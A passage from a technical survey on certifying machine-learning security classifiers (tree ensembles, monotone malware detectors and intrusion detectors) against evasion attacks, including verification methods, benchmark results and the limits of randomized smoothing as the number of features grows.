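For larger problems, they merge a few trees at a time and stop early. Add a third tree to the example, which gives −0.3 if the flow has at most 1,000 bytes and +0.4 otherwise, and let the attacker again only add bytes. Taking the worst leaf of each tree separately gives −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the certificate fails. But the first tree's worst leaf needs more than 1,200 bytes and the third tree's needs at most 1,000. Merging these two trees leaves three possible sums:

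| Forward bytes | Tree 1 + tree 3 |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | +0.3 |
| 1,001 to 1,200 | +1.0 |
| Above 1,200 | +0.2 |

The worst total is now 0.2 + 0.3 = +0.5, and the certificate holds. Each round of merging removes more impossible combinations. Stopping early is safe because any impossible combinations that remain can only make the classifier look less robust than it is.

The next table compares this bound with the integer program on boosted trees. Distances are averages in the L-infinity norm, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Webspam contains spam web pages, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements.

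| Model | Exact distance | Time per input | Distance certified by merging | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webspam, ordinary training | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |
| Webspam, robust training | 0.015 | 84 s | 0.011 | 0.3 s |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5 s |
| MNIST, robust training | 0.264 | 615 s | 0.253 | 13 s |
| HIGGS, ordinary training | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |
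| HIGGS, robust training | 0.0084 | 59 min | 0.0063 | 1.4 s |

The faster method certified at least 66% of the exact distance in these cases. Dropping the whole-number requirement saved little time and gave much weaker results. On HIGGS with ordinary training, it took 50 minutes to certify a distance of 0.00035. Robust training made a larger difference than the choice of verifier, increasing the exact distance for Webspam about twentyfold.

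Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that their method works with any box in place of the L-infinity ball. It therefore handles fixed columns, one-way changes and separate limits for each column without extra work. It doesn't handle linear relations between columns, because boxes that overlap in pairs may then have no common point that the attacker can reach. For example, if crossing a threshold in each of three columns requires 200 units, an attacker limited to 400 units in total can cross any two but not all three. A graph that records only pairs would wrongly allow all three.

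Veritas, the tool introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020), checks constraints during the search. It builds combinations of leaves one leaf at a time, always extending the combination that could still reach the most damaging total. It discards a partial combination as soon as no record that reaches all of its leaves can satisfy the constraints. The paper demonstrates this with one-hot fields and a limit on the number of changed features. For linear relations, each check would be a small linear program.

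Veritas can stop at any time with an upper and a lower bound on the worst total, often with a concrete counterexample. In 12,600 calculations on MNIST, its bound was always at least as tight as the merging method's. Veritas reached the merging method's best bound sooner in 98% of them, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%.

### Attackers described by rules

A box can't represent a limit on the attacker's total effort, where making one change leaves less for others. *Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker by a budget and a list of rules. Each rule names a column, the values for which the rule applies, the amount the attacker may add and how much of the budget the change uses. In the paper's census example, a divorced person can claim never to have married by using 1 unit of the budget, and adding up to $2,000 of capital gains uses 50 units.

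For the two-tree flow, one rule might add up to 100 bytes and use 100 units of the attacker's budget, while another might add a SYN packet and use 200. Each use of a rule counts against the budget, so adding the 301 bytes needed to cross the first threshold takes four uses and 400 units. An attacker with a budget of 400 units then can't also add a SYN packet.

*Treant* is also a training method. When it chooses a threshold, it assumes that the attacker will move each record that can cross the threshold to whichever side causes the greater error. Later splits could give the attacker better options, so the method carries constraints down the tree to prevent this.

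Calzavara and colleagues measured accuracy under attack by listing every attack that could change the result of a test, so their figures are exact for the test records and the stated rules. The table compares *Treant* with Kantchelian and colleagues' hardening method at the largest budget for each dataset.

| Dataset | Columns | Share of the larger class | Accuracy under attack, hardened trees | Accuracy under attack, *Treant* |
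|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 13 | 75% | 78.8% | 84.2% |
| Wine quality | 12 | 63% | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Credit default | 24 | 78% | 77.7% | 80.9% |

An attacker cannot evade a model that always predicts the larger class, so its score, in the third column, is the baseline. On the credit data, *Treant* beat it by only about three points, and the hardened trees did not beat it.

An attacker who can flip K yes/no features has 2ᴷ options, so listing every attack quickly becomes impossible. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) avoids the list by writing both the attacker and the tree as computer programs. Its tool, TreeCert, then uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single ones. For the flow above, TreeCert could track the attacker's possible byte counts as a range from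 900 to 1,300. If every leaf the set can reach has the correct label, TreeCert certifies the record.

The sets TreeCert uses may include values the attacker can't produce, so it can overestimate the error rate but never misses an attack. Where an exact calculation was possible, the overestimate was at most 0.02. The implemented tool handles only single trees, and extending it to ensembles is future work.

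TreeCert's attackers follow the same kind of rules as *Treant*'s, but the method accepts any program as the attacker. Such a program could add bytes to a packet and recompute the total, mean and maximum in the same step. That would bring the certificate closer to changes in the traffic itself, provided the analysis could track the links between columns precisely enough.

### Separate costs for raising and lowering a feature

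Chen, Wang and colleagues give each feature one cost for increases and another for decreases, each at one of four levels from negligible to high. For links in Twitter spam, they rate the cost of lengthening the geographical route of a redirection chain as negligible. They rate the cost of shortening it as high because the spammer would need servers in other places. Posting more tweets has a medium cost, and posting fewer has a negligible cost.

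The levels set how far each feature can move in each direction during training, which gives every record an asymmetric box of allowed changes. For testing, Chen, Wang and colleagues put the costs into Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program and search for the evasion with the lowest total cost. When the solver proves that it has found the minimum, this certifies that no attack with a lower total cost exists.

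On a Twitter spam dataset with about 296,000 links for training and 127,000 for testing, evading the best of 19 robust models took 10.6 times as much weighted feature change as evading an ordinarily trained model. The researchers chose the weights, so the figure does not measure a spammer's financial cost. Training against larger changes usually reduced accuracy and did not always increase robustness.

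### Ensembles designed for fast verification

A defender can also choose a model that is easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces large-spread ensembles, in which the thresholds that different trees use for the same column are far apart. If the gap is more than twice the largest change the attacker can make, the attacker can cross thresholds on that column in at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore never need to change the same column, so they can't conflict.

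This lets verification run in polynomial time. When each column has its own limit, the verifier finds each tree's worst reachable leaf and adds up the results. When the columns share a budget and the trees decide by majority vote, it calculates the smallest change that flips each tree's vote and starts with the tree that needs the least change.

In the three-tree example, the thresholds of 1,000 and 1,200 bytes are 200 bytes apart, so the ensemble qualifies only if the attacker can change the total by less than 100 bytes. If the attacker can increase a column's value without limit, no gap between thresholds is wide enough, so the ensemble qualifies only if no more than one tree tests that column.

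The 2023 work obtains these ensembles by pruning ordinary ones. On public datasets, the pruned ensembles lost a limited amount of predictive power and were usually more robust than ordinary ensembles. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the approach from majority voting to boosted trees. Each boosted tree contributes a different amount to the total, so the verifier has to account for both the input change needed to alter a tree's output and the effect on the total. The paper treats this as an optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently in practical cases.

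### A test on network traffic

Zaro applied the integer program to intrusion detectors in November 2026, using a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of recorded attacks and ordinary traffic. The random forest had 100 trees, and the boosted XGBoost model had 300. The attacker could change each of the 42 permitted columns by up to 0.2 or 0.5 on a standardised logarithmic scale. For the median column, 0.2 allows roughly a doubling and 0.5 a fivefold increase. Counts had to stay whole numbers, and minimum, mean and maximum values had to follow Zaro's ordering rule.

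| Largest change | Random forest, certified | Random forest, upper limit | XGBoost, certified | XGBoost, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The percentages are shares of attack flows, with up to 200 flows sampled per attack type in each of five runs. The upper limits count undecided flows as robust. Across all runs, the solver found 55 evasions and left 49 flows undecided.

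Zaro's own heuristic search at 0.2 left XGBoost detecting 99.7% of the flows, fewer than the 100.0% certified. An attack cannot push detection below the certified rate on the same flows under the same rules, so the two figures must come from different flows or different rules.

The program left out the identities that link totals, means and rates, so some of the 55 evasions may be records that no traffic could produce. The omission doesn't invalidate the certificates.

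The choice of which columns to hold fixed matters more. Zaro suggests, but does not test, that the trees are so robust because many of their splits use server responses and TCP flags, which the attacker was assumed unable to change. But Li classes TCP flags and the initial window size as directly controllable by the sender, and Zaro's certificates don't cover changes to either. In the two-tree example, the certificate for unlimited bytes holds only because the SYN count is fixed. An attacker who can also send a second SYN packet can lower the total to −0.7.

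## Monotone models and verified rules that hold for every input

An exact verifier for decision trees checks one record at a time. A defender can instead build a classifier with a global property, which holds for every input. The simplest such property is monotonicity, which means that raising a feature's value never lowers the malware score. An attacker who can only add things to a file then cannot lower its score, however much they add.

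### Why additions cannot hide malware

Let φ(z) be the feature vector of a file z, f the classifier's malware score and τ the score at which it reports malware. Suppose that f is monotone and that no change T available to the attacker lowers any feature. Then:

1. φ(T(z)) ≥ φ(z) in every feature, so f(φ(T(z))) ≥ f(φ(z)).
2. If f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, then f(φ(T(z))) ≥ τ, so the classifier still reports the altered file.

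The proof involves no radius or error probability, and it doesn't depend on how the defender scales the columns. It also implies that if a received file scores below τ, so does every file that an attacker could have turned into it by additions, so additions cannot have hidden malware that the classifier would otherwise have caught.

Both the classifier and its features must be monotone. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out that histograms are not. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes are zeros, their share is 10%, and appending 1,000 nonzero bytes cuts it to 5%. The count of zeros stays at 100, so a monotone classifier could use the count but not the share.

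The same work states a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. Its proof assumes that additions never lower a robust detector's score, although its definition of robustness only requires the verdict to stay "malicious". The result still holds if the processed feature is the verdict itself, coded as 0 or 1, but then it does not help find good features for a new detector.

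### Features that an attacker can only raise

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotone detector for Windows programs. It uses yes/no features, some of them recorded while the program ran in a sandbox, an isolated test system. They dropped features that an attacker can easily switch both on and off, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part of 8 of the 13 original categories. Several features needed rewriting first:

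| Original feature | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted company signed the file | An attacker can remove the signature | The signature is missing |
| The file uses a particular packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) | An attacker can switch packers | The file uses any packer |
| Separate features for libraries loaded at the start and while running | An attacker can swap one method for the other | The program loads the library by either method |
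| Number of files opened | Not a yes/no feature | The program opens at least 2 files, at least 4, at least 8 and so on |

Their data covered 1.1 million programs. In one set of tests, they trained the detectors only on scans made before the test scans. On average over five test dates, ordinary boosted trees with all the features detected 74.6% of the malware, with false alarms on 0.9% of harmless programs. The monotone trees detected 61.9%, with 1.0% false alarms. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 points the cost of security. Part of the difference may come from dropping about half of the 200,000 features, since they did not test an ordinary classifier on the reduced set.

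Running a monotone classifier alongside an ordinary one, and reporting a file if either flags it, recovers most of the lost detection. One such pair detected 72.9% of the malware with 1.1% false alarms. The monotone classifier alone caught 55.9%, and no addition can hide those files. The other 17 percentage points came from the ordinary classifier and have no such guarantee.

Microsoft adopted this arrangement for its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. Its monotone models detect less malware overall than the ordinary ones, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that the other models missed. Microsoft's monotone models ignore digital signatures because attackers have posed as real businesses to obtain trusted certificates. Incer and colleagues trust signatures only from well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in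 the training data. This assumption is safer, but malware signed with a stolen key would violate it.

### Non-negative weights

A neural network is monotone in its inputs if none of its weights are negative and its activation functions never decrease. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, enforce this by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the file is malicious if

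w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d ≥ |b|, with every wᵢ ≥ 0.

Features typical of harmless files end up with a weight of zero. They can influence the threshold |b| during training but not the score of a new file.

Fleshman and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on two million files: MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, and a linear classifier that looks for particular six-byte sequences. The attacks appended data to malicious files.

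| Detector | Accuracy without attack | Malware detected without attack | Evasion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 95.5% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Byte sequences, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 0% |

The remaining 0.6% should have been impossible, but the way MalConv pads files allowed it. MalConv fills short files up to 2.1 million positions with a marker, which the trained network counted as weak evidence of malware. Appended data replaced some of the markers and so removed some of that evidence. Random bytes worked as well as optimised ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest preventing this by fixing the marker's internal values at zero.

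*Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later attacks that evaded the non-negative MalConv and traces the weakness to the embedding layer, which turns each byte value into eight numbers. Changing a byte replaces its eight numbers, and some of the new ones may be lower even if none are negative. The detector is therefore not monotone in the file's bytes, even though the layers after the embedding are monotone, so a zero padding marker would not protect against an attacker who overwrites unused bytes. *Mal2GCN* instead applies non-negative weights to a graph neural network, and guarantees that injecting code into the functions of correctly detected malware cannot make it evade detection.

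### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* compares EMBER's features with 40 hand-picked features that an attacker without the source code cannot easily lower, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one (random guessing gives 50%). The last column gives the share of 200 detected malicious files that none of eight attacks could hide from the detector.

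| Features | Model | AUC | Not evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen by hand | Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |

A monotone model on EMBER's features lost accuracy and gained no robustness, because many of those features can decrease when an attacker adds content. Only the classifier in the last row has a robustness proof. Its AUC is 16 points lower than that of the classifier in the row above, which was almost as robust in these tests.

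*MalSets*, an Android malware detector presented in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), reduces this drawback by constraining only the last step of the model. It treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions the app requests and the functions it calls. A text encoder and a small neural network turn each string into 200 numbers. The model then takes the largest value in each of the 200 positions and computes a weighted sum of these maxima, with non-negative weights.

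If each string had two values instead of 200, an app with strings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5) would get the maxima (0.9, 0.5). An attacker who added a string with values (0.2, 0.7) would change the maxima to (0.9, 0.7). A new string can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the network that produces the values needs no constraint. The encoder also accepts strings that first appear after training, whereas detectors with a fixed feature list ignore them.

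Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on 30 months of later apps, about a tenth of which were malicious. Each month, the detectors learned from 400 newly labelled apps. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Type of detector | Unconstrained | Monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9% |
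| *MalSets* design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2% |

None of five attacks that transplant code from harmless apps evaded any of the monotone detectors. The strongest attack hid 96.5% of the malware that the unconstrained *MalSets* design had detected, but that design recovered much of its performance when the altered apps were included in its monthly training. With every malicious app under attack, its F1 score was 36.7, close to the monotone version's 38.4. Its score fell to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps from being selected for labelling. In this test, monotonicity lowered F1 by 9.7 points without an attack and raised it by 1.7 to 8.1 points under constant attack.

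Some of the accuracy lost to monotonicity is unavoidable. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector cannot report the malicious app without also reporting the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues found this overlap for 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but for only 3% when it used every string.

### Removal and replacement

An attacker can still lower a monotone score by removing malicious features. Rewriting the program can do this, as can packing it if the packer hides the features the detector reads.

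Replacement combines a removal with an addition. Suppose a detector adds 3 points for each call to the Windows function CreateFile and 1 point for each call to an equivalent function, CreateFileEx. The score is monotone in both counts, but replacing a CreateFile call with a CreateFileEx call lowers it by 2. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* uses this pair of functions to motivate ERDALT, which learns to combine features before a monotone network scores them. For example, the sum of the two counts does not change when one call replaces the other.

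ERDALT represents each type of attack by the change δ it makes to the feature vector. It trains a linear layer L so that no entry of L(δ) is negative. The effects of several changes add up, so no combination of them can lower the layer's outputs or the monotone network's score. The guarantee holds only if the training data include every possible δ and each change has the same effect on every program. In the experiment, ERDALT learned from 1,033 altered files. It reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER's features, and the attacks failed on 96.0% of the malware.

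A monotone classifier can also be certified against a limited number of removals. Suppose a file exceeds a linear classifier's threshold by 2.0 points, and its three heaviest yes/no features have weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Removing any two features lowers the score by at most 1.6 points, so the verdict stays the same, but removing all three heaviest lowers it by 2.1 and can reverse the verdict. The guarantee for two removals also covers any number of additions, and therefore two replacements.

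### Subtrees of a PDF file

The objects in a PDF form a tree, with subtrees directly under the root for the pages, the metadata, the actions that run on opening and so on. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) measure insertions and deletions by how many of these subtrees they affect, out of 42 possible subtrees in their data. Inserting a thousand harmless pages counts as one change because all of them belong to the pages subtree.

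Each of the detector's 3,514 yes/no features records whether a certain path exists in the tree. An insertion into the pages subtree can switch on up to 1,195 of these features, which allows up to 2¹¹⁹⁵ feature vectors. The verifier covers all of these vectors with one box, in which the absent paths of that subtree range from 0 to 1 and all other features stay fixed. Checking insertions into every subtree, one subtree at a time, takes 42 boxes per file, or 143,472 boxes for the 3,416 malicious test files.

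The verifier then propagates each box through the network to bound its output. For example, a network might have one input a between 0 and 1, two hidden values h₁ = a + 1 and h₂ = a + 2, and an output of h₁ − h₂ + 2, where a positive output means "malicious". Plain interval bounds put h₁ between 1 and 2, h₂ between 2 and 3, and the output between 0 and 2, so certification fails because the lower bound is not positive. But h₁ and h₂ depend on the same input, and the output is always (a + 1) − (a + 2) + 2 = 1. Chen and colleagues use symbolic intervals, which track such dependencies and give tighter bounds.

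Training also uses the bounds. For each malicious file, it minimises the network's ordinary error plus the largest error that the bounds allow anywhere in the box. The table compares the results, and its last four columns give certified accuracy on the malicious files.

| Model | False alarms | Deletions, one subtree | Deletions, two subtrees | Insertions, one subtree | Insertions, all subtrees |
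|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| Network trained on bounds for one subtree | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Same, plus unlimited insertions | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

The two models that withstand unlimited insertions have similar false-alarm rates, although one gets its guarantee from monotonicity and the other from training on bounds. The monotone trees do very badly on deletions, but their 7.67% result overstates the weakness because some of those deletions would also remove the exploit, which the attacker needs.

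Working attacks confirmed the weakness, though. Chen and colleagues moved the exploit to other places in the document where it could still run, and combined this with deletions. This evaded the monotone trees on every file by changing at most 10 features. Evading the network trained on bounds for one subtree required at least 263 changes. After three weeks of attacks, the last model in the table still detected 44% of the files.

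None of the certificates for malicious files cover attacks that insert malicious code into a harmless PDF. The monotone trees detected 48.8% of the files made this way, the last model detected 50.8%, and the network trained for one subtree detected none.

### Training on counterexamples

The PDF certificates hold for individual test files, and new malware may look different. In Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, the same lead author's group turned to global properties. They define five:

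| Property | Requirement for every input |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen feature never lowers the score |
| Stability | Setting a chosen feature to any value changes the score by at most a constant |
| High confidence | If the classifier is, say, 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing cheap features cannot make the verdict "benign" |
| Redundancy | Reversing such a confident verdict takes changes in every one of several groups of cheap features |
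| Small neighbourhood | Changing every feature by a small fraction of its standard deviation changes the score only slightly |

The rules depend on how difficult or expensive it is for an attacker to change each feature. In a detector for cryptojacking (websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency), only the name of a hash function is easy to change, because the attacker can replace it with an alias. The expense of changing a feature can determine the direction of a monotone rule. A Twitter account with more followers may get a lower spam score because followers cost money, but a spammer willing to pay can still buy them.

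The classifier is a list of if-then rules whose values add up to a score. Training repeats four steps:

1. Add new rules to improve accuracy.
2. Search for two inputs that together break a property. The integer program resembles the one for tree ensembles, but both inputs are free to vary.
3. If the search finds such a pair, turn it into a constraint on the rules' values.
4. Retrain under all the constraints collected so far, and return to step 2 until no such pair exists.

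In the cryptojacking example, more background threads should never make a site look less suspicious. The verifier finds that a site with one thread scores higher than the same site with three. The new constraint requires that the rules active for one thread not add up to more than those active for three. It applies to every pair of inputs that trigger the same two sets of rules, so fixing each counterexample removes a whole group of violations.

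The loop can fail if the constraints contradict each other, but it produced a classifier in every reported case. A detector for Twitter spam accounts satisfied all five properties at once. Its detection rate was 5.4% lower and its false-alarm rate 0.1% higher than those of ordinary boosted trees.

A rule with a confidence threshold protects only files that the classifier scores at or above that threshold. Under a 98% rule, a file rated 97% likely to be malicious has no protection, and a classifier that never reaches 98% satisfies the rule without protecting any file. The share of malware that reaches the threshold therefore matters as much as the proof. Chen and colleagues address part of this problem by also requiring stability, which limits the effect of each chosen feature at every confidence level.

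### Rules over packets

Flood and colleagues apply global rules to network flows. They write the rules in Vehicle, a language for stating requirements on neural networks, and check them with Marabou, an exact verifier. Their main networks use the protocol, the time since the last flow between the same two hosts, and the sizes, time gaps, TCP flags and directions of the flow's first ten packets. The researchers leave out features that depend strongly on each other, such as the mean and standard deviation of packet sizes, because Vehicle supports only simple arithmetic and logic.

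For port scans by the tool nmap, for instance, the rule requires the classifier to output "malicious" if the first three packets have sizes close to those of a standard scan and the previous flow between the hosts was very recent. The other features can take any valid value. Further rules describe a normal opening of a web connection, floods of rapid requests, and attacks that delay their packets.

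Verifying a rule for every combination of packet directions takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks for ten packets. Flood and colleagues kept only four common combinations, which reduced the checks to 16. Those four account for about 60% of the malicious training flows, so the proof does not cover the remaining 40%. Some rules also needed more than 40 corrections.

None of the nmap rules held before special training. This training searched each rule's region for flows the network misclassified and added them to the training data with the correct label. The table shows F1 scores on traffic from sources not used in training.

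| Test | Ordinary training | Training with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, another public dataset | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Denial of service, newly generated traffic | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| SSH password guessing, another public dataset | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| FTP password guessing, newly generated traffic | 0.49 | 0.89 |

For the networks in the last two rows, the only attacks in the training data were denial-of-service attacks, which involve rapid repetition, as password guessing does. LUCID, a published denial-of-service detector, scored 0.54 and 0.55 on the first two tests. It was not given the experts' knowledge, so the comparison shows the value of that knowledge more than the value of verification. The extra training data produced the improvement, while the proof confirmed that the network satisfied the rules.

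The verified rules covered 82.8% of the denial-of-service flows in the test data and 57.4% of the SSH attacks. They covered only 2.2% and 0.1% of the harmless flows, so they guarantee almost nothing about false alarms. Checking one rule took 41 seconds for a network with about 44,000 parameters and five and a half hours for one with 2.8 million.

Plain interval bounds require much less expert work, because nobody has to write rules about handshakes or floods. Nowroozi, Taheri and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of machine learning based intrusion detection against adversarial perturbation*, use them to train and certify intrusion detectors for changes from 0.0001 to 0.9. ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, worked better in shallow networks, and the S-shaped tanh function worked better in deep ones. However, a uniform interval around every feature has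 the same problems as any norm ball. If the features run from 0 to 1, an interval of 0.9 in each direction covers nearly every possible flow. Interval bounds also work with boxes of other shapes, as in the PDF detector, so a defender could fix the server's columns and allow packet counts only to increase.

### Wrong rules and missing margins

A verifier can prove that a network satisfies a rule even if the rule is wrong. In the paper by Flood and colleagues, the printed rule for request floods ends with "benign", apparently a misprint for "malicious". Another rule labels a flow malicious unless, among other conditions, its first packet has exactly 52 bytes. Linux computers commonly open connections with 60-byte packets, so a network that satisfied this rule as printed would label their ordinary web traffic malicious.

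Counterexamples show where the network violates a rule, but they can't expose a bad rule that the network satisfies. Defenders therefore also need to test the rules on recorded traffic, by counting how many harmless flows each "malicious" rule would flag. Monotone models depend on expert judgement too, since someone has to decide which features an attacker can't lower, and such judgements can differ, as the disagreement over digital signatures shows.

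A global proof also gives no margin for an individual flow. The flood rule treats a request that arrives a millisecond after the previous one the same as a request just inside the time limit. An attacker who waits slightly longer than the limit falls outside the rule, where the network's output is unproved. But slowing down weakens a flood, so a limit on something the attack needs, such as speed, is harder to escape than a limit on packet padding.

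A defender can calculate a local margin for the same classifier, as in the example with two removable features, or use a verifier on individual flows. A certificate with a fixed radius can't replace a monotone detector, because some changes, such as appending data, have no practical limit.

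## How certification scales with the number of features

A flow record may have 25 features, while EMBER's malware vector has 2,381. Extra features can make the attacker's total change larger, cause noise to obscure more of the input, and slow the calculation, though these effects are much greater for some methods than for others.

### From a limit per feature to an L2 radius

Suppose a defender wants to prove that changing every feature by up to 0.05 cannot alter the classifier's answer. Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 radius, which must be at least 0.05√d to cover a change of 0.05 in each of d features. The last column of the table gives the noise level σ at which 200 unanimous votes certify that radius.

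| Features changed | Example | L2 radius needed | σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Columns the sender controls in CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 27 | Columns the sender controls in RT-IoT2022 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 83 | All columns in RT-IoT2022 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 768 | EMBER features that appended bytes can alter | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| 2,381 | All EMBER features | 2.44 | 1.34 |

If features run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1.34 is wider than their range, so a classifier could learn little from any single feature. Taking more votes instead of adding noise scales poorly. At σ = 0.25, 27 unanimous votes are enough to certify changes to 14 features. Certifying changes to 400 features requires a radius of 1.0, the same as for a flag flip, and takes hundreds of thousands of unanimous votes.

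Conversely, a certified radius of 0.05 over 14 features allows only 0.013 in each if all change. Li therefore also reports certified accuracy at the converted radii of 0.187, 0.250 and 0.260 for the three traffic datasets. It ranged from 55% to 100% and was up to 17 points lower than at a radius of 0.05. The RT-IoT2022 results, about 65% for both language models, came from models trained on four noisy copies of each flow.

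The factor √d matters only if the attacker changes many features. Changing a single feature by a given amount produces a change of the same length whether the vector has 14 features or 2,381.

### Why other noise doesn't help much

Several groups proved in 2020 that replacing the Gaussian noise cannot remove this factor. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution for each feature. For an L_q norm with q above 2, the largest provable radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/q), which is 1/√d for L-infinity. With two classes and a vote share p for the winner, their bound is

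largest change per feature ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9, this upper bound is 2.24σ/√d. Gaussian noise certifies 1.28σ/√d, so no other noise of this kind can improve on it by more than 75% at that vote share.

The proof uses a classifier that adds up all d features and compares the total with thresholds. If an attacker raises each feature by ε, the total rises by εd. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each feature partly cancels in the sum, so the total's standard deviation is only σ√d. With ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.25, the total of 14 features rises by 0.70, while its standard deviation is 0.94. The total of 2,381 features rises by 119, while its standard deviation is 12, so the totals for noisy copies of the original and altered inputs hardly overlap.

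If an attacker spreads an L2 budget R evenly over all d features, each can move by only R/√d. Their total then rises by R√d, while the noise in the total is still σ√d. The ratio of the two doesn't depend on d, so L2 radii do not shrink as features are added. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an L2 bound that is consistent with this, even though it contains the factor 5/√d. The bound multiplies that factor by the radius of a ball holding roughly a share p of the noise. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, that radius is about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ regardless of d.

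Uniform noise certifies smaller changes to each feature than Gaussian noise does. By Kumar and colleagues' argument, it can certify a change of at most 2√3σ(1 − 2^(−1/d)) per feature when there are d features, and this limit shrinks roughly as 1/d. For 14 features at σ = 0.25, the limit is 0.042 even if every vote agrees, whereas 200 unanimous votes under Gaussian noise certify 0.122. Solving Li's open problem, an L-infinity certificate from uniform noise over several traffic columns, therefore seems to offer little at this noise level.

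Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated across features. To protect every base classifier, the distribution must stay almost the same when shifted by any change the attacker can make. For a fixed L-infinity radius, this forces the variance on at least 99% of the features to grow in proportion to d, the number of features. They conclude that certifying an L2 radius and dividing it by √d gives almost the best L-infinity radius that smoothing can certify.

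*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to noise that varies from input to input. Its only condition on accuracy is that some base classifier can still distinguish two inputs at least a distance of 1 apart after smoothing. Under that condition, vote shares alone cannot certify an L-infinity radius that shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, where d is the number of features, or an L2 radius that grows with d.

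### What the limits assume

These results apply to certificates that must hold for every classifier with the observed vote shares, but extra information about the classifier can rule out the worst cases. Yang and colleagues mention an existing algorithm that measures many more properties of the base classifier but takes 100 times as long.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead takes a second vote under noise that stays close to the input. If the base classifier makes no mistakes under small noise, and the number of features d is large enough, the method can certify an L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d. The allowance per feature then stays at 0.02σ however many features there are, which is only 0.005 at σ = 0.25. This guaranteed minimum exceeds the radius that 200 unanimous votes already give only when there are more than about 8,300 features. In tests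 on photographs, the method certified larger radii than ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples, and the predicted growth appeared with 200,000 to 800,000. Few defenders could run that many samples through a large language model. The paper also describes the benefit of using gradients as relatively marginal, which fits the small gains MARS achieved on most traffic.

Redundant features can also offset the loss. Kumar and colleagues reduced small photographs from 32 × 32 pixels to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8. At low noise, certified radii were larger at higher resolutions, even in Lp norms with p above 2, because neighbouring pixels repeat information and the classifier can average out their noise. The benefit largely disappeared when they compared different tasks. L2 radii were similar for ImageNet, whose inputs have 150,528 numbers, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose inputs have 3,072.

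Repeating a flow column would not make it safer. Averaging four copies with independent noise halves the noise, so the defender can double σ without making the average noisier than a single copy was. But changing the column now alters all four copies, which doubles the ℓ2 length of the change and cancels the benefit of the larger σ.

### How encoding inflates the count

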